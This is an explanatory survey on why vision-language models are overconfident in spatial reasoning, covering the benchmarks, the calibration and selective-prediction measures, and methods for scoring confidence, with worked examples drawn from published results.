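# Overconfidence of vision-language models in spatial reasoning, and how to tell their reliable answers from the others

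## Spatial questions, confidence and how reliability is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and returns either more text or a score for how well the input text fits the image. VLMs can caption photographs and answer questions about them, including many about where things are. A spatial relation is where one object is relative to another, such as left of, above, behind or inside it. VLMs often get these simple relations wrong, and they may assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one. This matters most when a machine acts on the answer. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, give robot navigation, autonomous driving and image editing as examples, and argue that knowing which answers to trust is as important in these applications as getting better answers.

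Some VLMs write their answer. BLIP-2, LLaVA and the Qwen-VL models are of this kind. Tumu and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions*, describe LLaVA as a vision encoder from CLIP joined to a language decoder: the encoder turns the image into vectors, and the decoder continues the text with those vectors as part of its input. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). CLIP itself writes nothing. It turns the image into one vector and a caption into another, and returns the similarity of the two, so the user has to supply the candidate answers. Imran and Lee do this by putting five relations (left, right, above, below, near) one after another into the same short sentence about objects o₁ and o₂, and taking the relation r with the highest similarity:

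r̂ = argmaxᵣ sim(image vector, text vector of "The o₁ is r of the o₂")

A spatial question usually comes in one of two forms. One gives a statement, such as "The cat is left of the laptop", and asks whether it is true. The other is open, such as "Where is the cat relative to the laptop?" The yes/no form allows two kinds of error: affirming a false statement and denying a true one. A model that tends to answer "yes" will make many errors of the first kind and few of the second. The open form is harder to grade because more than one answer can be right, as when the cat is both left of the laptop and above it.

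Confidence, in what follows, is any number attached to an answer that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. Where it comes from depends on the model and on the form of the question. For yes/no questions Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, compute a margin,

m = log p(yes) − log p(no),

take "yes" as the answer when m is zero or more, and use the size of the margin, |m|, as the confidence. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a margin of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.9. For open questions Imran and Lee take the probability of the first generated token from BLIP-2, and from CLIP simply the highest similarity score. These numbers live on different scales. A probability of 0.9 can be held against an accuracy of 90%, whereas a raw margin or similarity can only put answers in order until someone converts it into a probability.

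### The test sets

Most of the work on this subject uses the same few collections of labelled images. The largest spatial collection is VSR, which Liu, Emerson and Collier (2023) introduced in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*. It pairs photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with more than 10,000 true or false English statements covering 66 relations, such as "under", "in front of" and "facing". People can get over 95% of the statements right, while the best models of the time got about 70% and guessing gets about 50%. *CREG* (2026) counts 5,621 true statements, including 1,181 of the 2,195 in the test split, so a model that always answered "true" would score 54% on that split.

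VSR's statements do not all use the same frame of reference, so "left" may mean the viewer's left or the left side of the object itself. The dataset also has no object boxes (rectangles that mark where each object is), and when *CREG* matched the names in the true statements to COCO's annotations, it found a match for both objects in only 21% of cases. CLIP does not fit the true/false format, because a similarity score has no natural cutoff between "false" and "true"; *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) leaves CLIP out of its VSR tests because the task requires a true/false label. Researchers therefore tend to use the part of VSR that suits their method, so two results "on VSR" may rest on quite different questions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues keep the 1,249 test statements whose relation has a usable opposite, which excludes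 "near" and some other relations. Imran and Lee train on one selection of 705 samples and test on another of 312.

What'sUp removes a different problem. A model can often guess a relation without looking at the picture, because mugs, for example, usually stand on tables. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, took 820 photographs of household objects in 205 sets of four, changing only the relation within each set. One set, for example, shows the same mug on, under, left of and right of the same table. About half the pictures show an object with a table or chair. The rest show two objects of similar size on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other, and none of these arrangements is more usual than the others. Directions follow the viewer's perspective. The model must pick the right caption out of four, so chance is 25%.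 People got all of a sample of 100 items right, while the best of the 18 models in the 2023 paper got 48%.

What the score means depends on how the model picks its caption. Most of those 18 models return a score for each caption, and the caption with the highest score counts as the model's choice. For models that generate text, Kamath and colleagues ask four separate questions ("Is the mug on the table?", "Is the mug under the table?" and so on) and give the point if the probability of "yes" is highest for the true one. A model could thus answer "yes" to all four and still earn the point. Liu, Qiu and colleagues treat the same material more strictly, as 3,280 separate yes/no statements of which one in four is true. A model that answered "no" every time would then be right 75% of the time, so an accuracy figure for What'sUp can mislead if it is quoted without the scoring method.

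Kamath and colleagues also drew two larger sets from existing collections, COCO-spatial (2,687 images) and GQA-spatial (1,451 images), each with two mutually exclusive captions per image. In *GSR-BENCH*, Rajabi and Košecká (2024) added boxes, object outlines and depth maps to all three sets (4,958 images in total) to test whether a model has located the objects as well as named the relation. An object detector, a segmentation model and a depth estimator produced these annotations, so a disagreement between a model and the annotated box can be the detector's error. Rajabi and Košecká also found that models' choices shifted with the position of the right option in the list, so they ask each question several times with the options in a different order and count it as right only if every answer is right. Liu, Qiu and colleagues use a subset of GSR-Bench, 1,438 yes/no statements about two objects,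 half of them true, and give their method none of the boxes or depth maps.

### The measures

Write y for the correct answer, ŷ for the model's answer and c for its confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers with confidence p, exactly the share p is right. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) puts this as

P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Real data never contain enough answers at each exact value of p to check this directly. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls the most common measure of miscalibration. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size. In the notation of *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018),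 with Bₗ for the answers in bin l:

ECE = Σₗ (|Bₗ| / N) · |acc(Bₗ) − conf(Bₗ)|

ECE does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out, because its formula drops the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence minus accuracy keeps the sign and is positive for an overconfident model. Binning can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the binned figure can fall far below the true calibration error.

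AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c of a right answer > c of a wrong answer) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random. Liu, Qiu and colleagues report two versions, both as percentages. Their error AUROC separates all wrong answers from right ones. Their hallucination AUROC separates false statements that the model affirmed from all other answers, including true statements that it wrongly denied.

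Selective prediction means accepting some answers and abstaining on the others, or passing them to a person. Let A be the set of answers whose confidence reaches a threshold τ. Then

coverage = |A| / N

selective risk = (number of wrong answers in A) / |A|

Raising τ lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if the confidence ranks answers well. An evaluation can fix either quantity and report the other. Liu, Qiu and colleagues fix coverage at 80% and report the accuracy of the remaining answers, which is one minus the selective risk. Imran and Lee fix a target accuracy, such as 60%, and report the share of answers they can keep.

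Selective risk treats both kinds of yes/no error alike. Someone who builds on the accepted answers may mind an invented relation more than a missed one, and for this Liu, Qiu and colleagues use the false-assertion rate at 80% coverage, H-FPR@80. With A now the 80% of answers that have the highest confidence:

H-FPR@80 = |{i in A : ŷᵢ = yes, yᵢ = no}| / |{i in A : yᵢ = no}|

H-FPR@80 is the percentage of false statements that the model affirmed, counting only accepted answers. Suppose a system accepts 80 answers out of 100, 40 of the 80 concern false statements, and the model affirmed 10 of those 40. H-FPR@80 is then 25%. If the model also denied two true statements among the accepted answers, it made 12 errors in 80, so selective risk is 15%.

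The lowest achievable H-FPR@80 depends on the model's answers, however good its confidence score is. Suppose a model judges 100 statements, 75 of them false, as in What'sUp, and affirms 60 of the false ones. Even a perfect confidence score can reject only 20 answers. At best, that leaves 40 affirmed among the 55 false statements still accepted, so H-FPR@80 is still 73%. A high figure may therefore mean that the confidence score is poor, or only that the model affirms too many false statements for rejecting 20% of its answers to bring the figure low.

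### Ten answers, six of them right

Suppose a model answers ten spatial questions and gets six right. The table compares three ways it might have assigned confidence to its answers.

| Confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Wrong answers among the six most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.4 on average, with ties broken at random |
| 0.9 for right answers, 0.8 for wrong ones | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
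| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 on average, with ties broken at random |

If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to all ten answers and six are right, it is overconfident by 0.3, and its confidence doesn't help find the four errors. If it gives 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.8 to the four wrong ones, it is nearly as overconfident, by 0.26 on average, but a threshold of 0.85 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, for a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of zero. ECE in this second case depends on the bins. It is 0.26 if all ten answers share a bin, and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 if the two groups fall into separate bins. If the model gives 0.6 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones because any threshold accepts all ten or none.

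Calibration can also improve without making wrong answers any easier to find. The standard remedy for inflated confidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number T, chosen on labelled examples, before they become probabilities. It outperformed more elaborate corrections on the image-classification tasks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For yes/no answers, the confidence of 0.9 in the first row of the table corresponds to a margin of 2.2 between the two raw scores. Dividing by about 5.4 reduces the margin to 0.41, which is a confidence of 0.6. This turns the first row into the third and removes the calibration error, but the four wrong answers are as hard to find as before. In the second row, the same division would shrink the confidences without changing their order, so the AUROC would stay the same.

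"Overconfident" therefore covers three faults that need different remedies. A model may give inflated confidence scores, which rescaling on labelled examples can correct. It may fail to rank, so that wrong answers score as high as right ones. Rescaling cannot fix that, and the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as further questions to the model or an independent check of where the objects are. Or it may fail to abstain, and answer even when its own confidence is low or the image does not settle the question. In the second row, the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but all four wrong answers still reach the user unless somebody sets a threshold and gives the system a way to decline. Authors do not always make clear which fault they mean. Imran and Lee use "systematic overconfidence" to mean consistent wrong answers with high token probabilities,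 but the AUROC they report tests for a failure to rank and would be the same if every token probability were halved.

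## How to show that a model is overconfident on spatial relations

A test for overconfidence should show whether a model's confidence is too high, whether that confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, or both. The test has four steps: collect true and false statements about the same images, record the model's answer and confidence for each statement, compare confidence with accuracy, and check whether discarding the least confident answers removes errors.

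### The four steps

For a photograph of a cat to the left of a laptop, the model judges one statement that puts the cat on the left and another that puts it on the right. Both concern the same objects and picture, so if the model gets only one right, poor visibility is not the reason. The false statements are essential because a model that says "yes" to everything gets every true statement right. It is best to leave out relations without a clear opposite, such as "near", and to specify whose left and right the statements mean.

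The tester then presents every statement to the model with the same wording and records log p(yes) and log p(no), which give both the answer and the confidence. The wording could affect the confidence. In the RECAP study, Liu and colleagues presented each statement to Qwen3-VL-8B in four wordings and compared how the answers ranked by confidence under each. The rank correlation between two wordings averaged 0.91 on VSR and 0.95 on What'sUp, so the ranking hardly depends on the wording for this model. Other models may be more sensitive to wording.

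To compare confidence with accuracy, the tester turns the margin m into a probability for the chosen answer, counting only "yes" and "no":

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|m|))

Mean confidence minus accuracy is worth computing separately for "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose a model says "yes" 80 times with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 48 times, and says "no" 20 times with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 19 times. It is overconfident by 0.17 overall, but it is overconfident by 0.30 on its "yes" answers and underconfident by 0.35 on its "no" answers.

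A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and 1.4 points with 1,249. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because a model that misjudges one statement about an image tends to misjudge others about the same image. Liu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole images, or whole groups of four statements, when they estimate their error margins.

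The last step is to discard the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence and recompute the accuracy and the share of false statements that the model affirms. Discarding a random 20% would on average change neither figure, so comparing the filtered figures with the unfiltered ones shows whether filtering by confidence helped.

### What the RECAP study found

Liu and colleagues ran most of this test on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They mainly studied a method that checks an answer by asking about the opposite relation, but they also report how well plain confidence does. They give only ranges for the share of false statements the models affirmed before filtering: 21.8 to 27.4% for Qwen, and 67.2 to 86.3% across InternVL and LLaVA.

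The exact figures can be calculated from the paper's supplement. On What'sUp, where three quarters of the statements are false, dividing false affirmations by false statements gives a rate of 78.4% for InternVL and 68.8% for LLaVA. The top of the range, 86.3%, must then be InternVL's rate on VSR. Its false affirmations there make up 40.2% of the 1,249 statements, or 502, so 582 of the statements are false. That count also reproduces the published rates for the other two models. In the table, "before" means all answers and "after" means the 80% with the highest confidence.

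| Model and test set | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) | False statements affirmed before → after (%) | Error AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSR | 53.3 | 79.6 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 16.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, What'sUp | 44.5 | 78.3 → 82.7 | 27.4 → 23.6 | 69.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VSR | 92.5 | 58.7 → 62.1 | 86.3 → 94.6 | 62.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, What'sUp | 83.7 | 41.0 → 42.8 | 78.4 → 82.8 | 67.0 |
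| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VSR | 79.3 | 63.3 → 64.4 | 67.2 → 72.5 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, What'sUp | 75.7 | 47.5 → 46.0 | 68.8 → 75.8 | 52.3 |

Qwen's confidence helps filter out its errors, but only to a limited extent. On VSR, discarding the fifth of answers in which it is least confident raises its accuracy by 6 points and lowers the share of false statements it affirms by 5 points. A perfect ranking would have put nearly all of its errors in that fifth and raised accuracy to over 99%, so filtering by confidence achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

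At this setting, LLaVA's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Its error AUROC on What'sUp is 52.3, and discarding its least confident answers slightly lowers its accuracy. The accuracies after discarding are averages over 20 random splits, but the splitting doesn't explain the drop, since ranking all the answers together also gives 46.0%.

In three rows of the table, filtering raises both accuracy and the share of false statements that the model affirms. Both rise most for InternVL on VSR, where the effect of the filter can be roughly reconstructed from the published percentages. Before filtering, InternVL affirmed 502 of the 582 false statements and correctly denied the other 80. The filter removes about a quarter of the false affirmations but nearly three quarters of the correct denials. It also keeps about nine in ten of the true statements, so their share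 rises from 53% of all statements to about 60% of the accepted ones. Because InternVL nearly always says "yes", its accuracy rises with the share of true statements.

Filtering therefore makes InternVL's answers slightly more accurate overall but less reliable on false statements. About 38 in 100 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 41 in 100 without filtering. Among the accepted answers, the model affirms almost every false statement, and the filter discards most of the answers in which the model correctly rejected one. For a robot that acts on affirmed relations, I expect the small gain in accuracy would not make up for this.

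Eighty per cent coverage is also only one setting. Liu and colleagues report the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, which would equal the overall error rate if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. For LLaVA on What'sUp, this average is 44.8%, compared with an error rate of 52.5%. Its most confident answers must therefore be more accurate than the rest, even though discarding the least confident fifth doesn't lower the error rate.

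The results also vary with the relation and the test set, so a model's result on one test set is a poor guide to its behavior on another. On the What'sUp statements about depth ("in front of" and "behind"), InternVL affirms 99.3% of the accepted false ones. LLaVA's hallucination AUROC on these statements is 42.5, so its false affirmations tend to have higher confidence than its other answers. The order of the two models reverses on GSR-Bench, where LLaVA affirms 94.6% of the accepted false statements, InternVL 47.1%, and Qwen only 2.5%.

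### The habit of saying yes

InternVL and LLaVA answer "yes" to between 75.7 and 92.5% of the statements, and Qwen to between 44.5 and 53.3%. A perfect model's yes rate would equal the share of statements that are true, which is 53% for this part of VSR and 25% for What'sUp. Qwen's rate matches that share on VSR. On What'sUp, all three models answer "yes" far too often, though Qwen does so much less than the other two.

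A bias toward "yes" can spoil a confidence score. Suppose the picture contributes some evidence to the margin, positive if it supports the statement and negative if it doesn't, and the model adds 2 whatever the picture shows. Confidence is the size of the resulting margin. If a false statement has strong evidence against it, −3, the margin is −1, and the model correctly answers "no" with a confidence of 1. If another false statement has weak evidence against it, −0.5, the margin is 1.5, and the model wrongly answers "yes" with a confidence of 1.5. A filter that removes the least confident answers first will discard the correct answer before the wrong one, which is the pattern in InternVL's results.

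A high yes rate can also come from a model that doesn't detect the relation and defaults to "yes". One test is to compare how often the model affirms true statements and how often it affirms false ones. If it doesn't detect the relation, the two rates should be about equal. On VSR, InternVL affirms 97.9% of the true statements and 86.3% of the false ones, compared with 80.8% and 21.8% for Qwen. The gap between InternVL's rates shows that it does respond to the relation, but the test is less sensitive when both rates are so close to 100%.

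A sharper test is a forced choice, in which the tester asks about all four What'sUp relations for the same picture and takes the one with the highest margin. A constant bias towards "yes" adds the same amount to all four margins, so it can't change which is highest. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen picks the right relation in 93.5% of cases, InternVL in 65.0% and LLaVA in 56.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A fixed preference for one relation can't explain these scores either, because each set shows the same two objects in all four arrangements, so always choosing "on" would be right for only one picture in four.

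So InternVL identifies the right relation much more often than its 41% accuracy on yes/no questions suggests. The habit doesn't explain all of its errors, however, because InternVL still picks the wrong relation in 35% of cases. It ranks the right relation second in 78% of those, which suggests that it often has some evidence for the right relation but not enough. LLaVA picks the wrong relation more often, in 43.5% of cases, and ranks the right one second in only 61% of those.

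One can also measure how well confidence predicts errors within each kind of answer. On What'sUp, LLaVA's error AUROC is 73.4 among its "yes" answers and 65.2 among its "no" answers, but only 52.3 when the two are combined. Its confidence does carry information about errors, but the same margin implies a different chance of being right for a "yes" than for a "no", since 96% of its "no" answers are right and only 32% of its "yes" answers are. On VSR, separating the answers helps very little. LLaVA's error AUROC there is 60.6 among "yes" answers and 59.4 among "no" answers, compared with 57.6 for both together.

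Temperature scaling does not remove a constant bias towards "yes". Subtracting a constant from every margin could remove it, but would also change the answers and their ranking by confidence. Neither method would help much where the model has failed to detect the relation.

### Calibration error on spatial tasks

Liu and colleagues' What'sUp results prove that two of the models are overconfident on that benchmark, although the paper doesn't report how far confidence exceeds accuracy. In a yes/no question, the chosen answer has a probability of at least 0.5, provided that "yes" and "no" are the only options. InternVL is right on 41% of the What'sUp statements, so its average confidence must exceed its accuracy by at least 0.09. By the same reasoning, LLaVA is overconfident by at least 0.025. The true gaps are probably much larger, but calculating them would require each model's average confidence.

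Published calibration errors for spatial relations are hard to find. The closest are in *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), which tests Qwen3-VL models on 13 benchmarks and has them state their own confidence. Before any extra training, the 4B model has an average accuracy of 51.6% and an ECE of 0.421, and plots of its confidence against its accuracy show that it is consistently overconfident. The 8B model's ECE is 0.401 in the results table, which matches the average of the table's 13 rows, although the paper's text gives 0.204.

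Two of the 13 benchmarks make up a "vision-dominant" group, but neither is about spatial relations. One involves counting objects in SuperCLEVR images, and the other consists of MathVerse problems that can't be solved without the diagram. A third benchmark, LogicVista, includes spatial reasoning along with four other skills, but the ECE of about 0.31 for both models covers all five together.

The counting results show that an ECE can mislead without its sign. The 8B model gets 91% of the questions right and has an ECE of 0.332. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, and the other 0.24 or more must be underconfidence. The 4B model gets 92% right and has an ECE of 0.025, but its AUROC is 0.517, so its confidence closely matches its accuracy but barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. On the MathVerse problems, the same model has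 an accuracy of 28.3% and an ECE of 0.508. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.283 of that, so at least 0.22 is overconfidence, though about geometry problems rather than where objects are.

Calibration error also depends on how one obtains the confidence, and it can change when the model reasons before answering. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports an ECE of 43.66% for GPT-4o-mini on MMStar, a general image benchmark, when confidence comes from token probabilities, but below 20% when the model states its confidence in words. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the ECE of one InternVL3 model's token probabilities on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, rises from 4.7% to 20.0% when the model reasons first. Someone measuring calibration error on spatial questions should therefore use the same prompts and the same kind of confidence as the finished system.

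### Flagship models and the limits of accuracy

There appears to be no published calibration error on spatial relations for the current flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5.1. The nearest results are for other tasks. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the stated confidence of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models with their accuracy on interactive visual grounding, which requires connecting words to what they refer to in an image. Across the models, expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.96. This would be expected if all the models gave roughly similar confidence. For example, if every model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer and none was right more than 90% of the time, ECE would equal 0.9 minus accuracy. Ranking the models by ECE would mostly repeat their ranking by accuracy, so the study relies on calibration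 plots instead.

Weaker evidence also suggests that flagship models' answers leave out uncertainty expressed in their reasoning. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the BAAI FlagEval Team used GPT-4.1 mini to review the reasoning of that year's leading models, and it often found clear uncertainty followed by a firm answer. On short factual questions without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong 18.6% of the time and never declined to answer. The team saw very similar reasoning behaviour on its 281 image questions. The findings about reasoning rely on another model's judgements of the text, though, and include no measure of confidence to compare with accuracy. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) is more directly relevant because it found that eight VLMs often fail to become cautious when an object is hidden or the perspective is misleading, but this is also evidence of a failure to abstain.

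The available results for the flagship models measure accuracy. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on four-option questions about direction, distance and size in simulated homes. On questions about a single image, GPT-6 Astra got 82.1% right, Gemini 3 77.8% and Fable 5.1 70.5%, while the best open-weight model got 51.8%. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B get over 85% of relative distance questions right and over 70% of those on direction and size, but do far worse when estimating actual measurements. *ROAM-Bench* (2026) scores numerical estimates by the size of the error, and finds that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol still miscount objects after passing checks on what they have observed.

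None of these results shows overconfidence. At 82.1% accuracy, GPT-6 Astra would be overconfident if its confidence averaged 0.95 and underconfident if it averaged 0.7. A model can be perfectly calibrated at 50% accuracy, or certain about every mistake at 95%. Accuracy alone shows overconfidence only when it falls below the lowest confidence the model could have had, as with InternVL on What'sUp. On a four-option question that minimum is 0.25, but even a score below it may not show overconfidence. Chen and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, so the 0.9% they report for the VLM inside one robot-control system may only mean that it rarely named an option.

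## Confidence taken from the model itself

The simplest way to get a confidence score for a spatial answer is to take it from the model that gave the answer, which requires no object detector, depth map or second model. There are five main signals of this kind, and the choice among them depends on how much access the user has to the model. A hosted model may return only text, while an open model also exposes its token probabilities and hidden states (the vectors each layer computes for each token).

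| Signal | What the user must be able to read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | One call |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Text | One call per wording |
| Agreement across sampled answers | Text | Several calls, often ten |
| Confidence stated in words | Text | One or two calls |
| Classifier on hidden states | Hidden states, plus labelled answers for training | Part of one call |

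### The probability of the answer

For a one-token answer such as "yes", the score is the probability of that token. A longer answer has a probability for each of its L tokens, and the usual score multiplies them:

P(answer) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(t_L | all earlier tokens)

When an answer's score is the product of its token probabilities, longer answers tend to score lower simply because they have more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, "in front of" scores 0.73 with three tokens and "behind" scores 0.9 with one. Taking the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens, removes this penalty. Using only the first token's probability also removes it, but if the answer begins "The cat is", the first token is "The", and its probability has little to do with where the cat is.

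This score requires no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. It measures how much more probability the model assigns to its answer than to the alternatives, so it misses errors where that difference is large. Such errors are common on spatial questions, as LLaVA's results on What'sUp showed.

The score means something different when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning as well as the image and the question. If the reasoning ends with "so the cat must be on the left", the token "left" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the cat is there. *The Cost of Reasoning* calls this implicit answer conditioning. The study compares four open models with and without a prompt to reason first, on four datasets: questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista), exam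 questions shown as images (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and photographs of pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet). None of these datasets tests spatial relations. Reasoning increased the calibration error of token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the average over all 16 rose from 0.245 to 0.322.

A masking experiment supports this explanation. The researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer in its reasoning, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They ranked the answers by this probability and scored the ranking by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers first removes errors as fast as possible and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random. The PRR was 0.141 with the reasoning intact and 0.475 with the answer blanked out, close to the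 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The length of the reasoning can't explain the inflated confidence, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

Blanking out the answer might be a less effective fix for spatial questions. A word like "left" can occur in the reasoning about several objects, so removing every instance would also remove some of the evidence. On MathVista, blanking out random tokens made the ranking much worse, which suggests that removing a few words can break some chains of reasoning.

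### Agreement across wordings and samples

Agreement between answers can be measured from their text alone. One method is to ask the same question in several wordings and use the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence score. Khan and Fu studied this in 2024 for models that return only text, to decide which visual questions a system should answer, and *The Cost of Reasoning* cites their work as a forerunner. The method detects answers that change with the wording. Spatial statements may produce few of these, since the four wordings in the RECAP study hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence ranking.

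The other version keeps the wording and samples the answer K times. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers can differ:

agreement = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / K

If the model answers directly with one token, sampling at the model's own probabilities only estimates the answer's probability, which an open model already provides. A "yes" with a probability of 0.9 will come up about nine times in ten. The estimate is also crude, because ten samples of a yes/no answer allow only six possible agreement scores, from 0.5 to 1. All ten samples agree 35% of the time when the answer's probability is 0.9 and 11% of the time when it is 0.8.

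Sampling becomes more useful when the model reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. Write x for the image and question, r for one line of reasoning and a for the answer. Then

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The token probability after reasoning is P(a | x, r) for the one line of reasoning r that the model wrote. Agreement estimates P(a | x), which averages over all the lines of reasoning it might have written. If half of them lead to "left" and half to "right", the token probability can be close to 1 each time while agreement is close to 0.5. Averaging the token probabilities of the ten samples doesn't fix this, since they can all be high even when the answers contradict one another.

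The results in *The Cost of Reasoning* fit this account. Reasoning lowered the calibration error of agreement among ten samples in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the average fell from 0.337 to 0.236. Token probability without reasoning was only slightly worse, at 0.245, and takes a single call. Sampling is therefore useful mainly because it lets the model reason without losing a usable confidence score.

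The ranking results vary more with the dataset. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with reasoning.

| Dataset | Token probability | Agreement, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

On the pet photographs, reasoning made agreement between sampled answers a worse way to rank them for all four models, and token probability without reasoning ranked better than either score with reasoning. Reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy there, from 79.3 to 76.2%. Recognising a breed takes little deduction, and the same is true of many questions about left and right. If spatial questions behave like the pet photographs, reasoning and sampling ten answers would take more computation and rank worse than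 reading one token probability, but if they behave like MathVista, sampling is clearly better. Someone choosing between the two should test both on their own spatial questions.

### How a repeated mistake passes every agreement test

Suppose a woman faces the camera with a cup in her left hand, so the cup is on the right of the picture. A model that always uses the viewer's directions will wrongly answer "right" when asked which side of her the cup is on from her own point of view. It gives the same answer in all ten samples, and again when the question asks which of her hands holds the cup. The agreement is 1, the same as for a question the model gets right every time.

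Agreement between sampled answers can reveal an error only if the model makes it in some samples and not in others. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this limitation. As the number of samples K grows, agreement approaches the probability that the model gives to its most likely answer, which can be far from the probability that the answer is right.

A small calculation shows how much this can cost. Say a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, always with full agreement. Of its 30 errors, 10 are haphazard and have an agreement of 0.6, while 20 come from the same mistake about whose left is meant and have an agreement of 1. The AUROC is then

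(10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.67

Rejecting the 10 haphazard errors raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. The remaining 90 answers all have the same score, so no threshold can reject the 20 errors among them without also rejecting the 70 right answers.

A tendency to answer "yes" causes the same problem. A model that affirms "The cat is left of the laptop" regardless of the picture will also affirm "The cat is to the laptop's left". Rephrasing keeps the correct answer the same, so a model can pass by giving matching answers without using the picture. To catch this, the second question must have a different correct answer from the first.

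### Confidence stated in words

A user can also simply ask for a confidence. The usual prompt tells the model to give its answer followed by a percentage, which takes one call and no access beyond the text. A variant puts the answer back to the model, asks "Is the above answer correct?", and computes

confidence = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This method needs a second call to the model and access to token probabilities. A model biased towards "yes" may show the same bias here, which would inflate the scores, though a constant bias would not change their order. The variant's value depends heavily on the model. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, its PRR on MathVista ranges from 0.022 for Gemma3-4B without reasoning to 0.711 for Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning.

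*Overconfidence is key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) was an early study of stated confidence in VLMs, but it used only 39 images. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was much larger and tested image and video questions, factual questions and visual mathematics, but it had no test set for spatial relations. Most of its models had a calibration error above 0.25 on most tasks. The plots for MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems, show that the error is mainly overconfidence.

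Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, were better calibrated. Both use the image itself in the intermediate steps of their reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions across many subjects, o3 had a calibration error of 0.047 and o4-mini 0.174, compared with 0.245 to 0.496 for the other eight models in the main comparison. Some of that gap could reflect higher accuracy. MathVista gives a fairer comparison because all ten models had similar accuracy on it, between 42.6 and 50.0%. On that benchmark, o3 had a calibration error of 0.242 and o4-mini 0.388, compared with 0.418 to 0.485 for the others.

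Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. Their evidence is thin. Both models they compare come from one company that hasn't published how it trained them, so something else in the training could be responsible for the improvement. Even if the conclusion is right, it may not hold for the models that OpenAI and others have released since.

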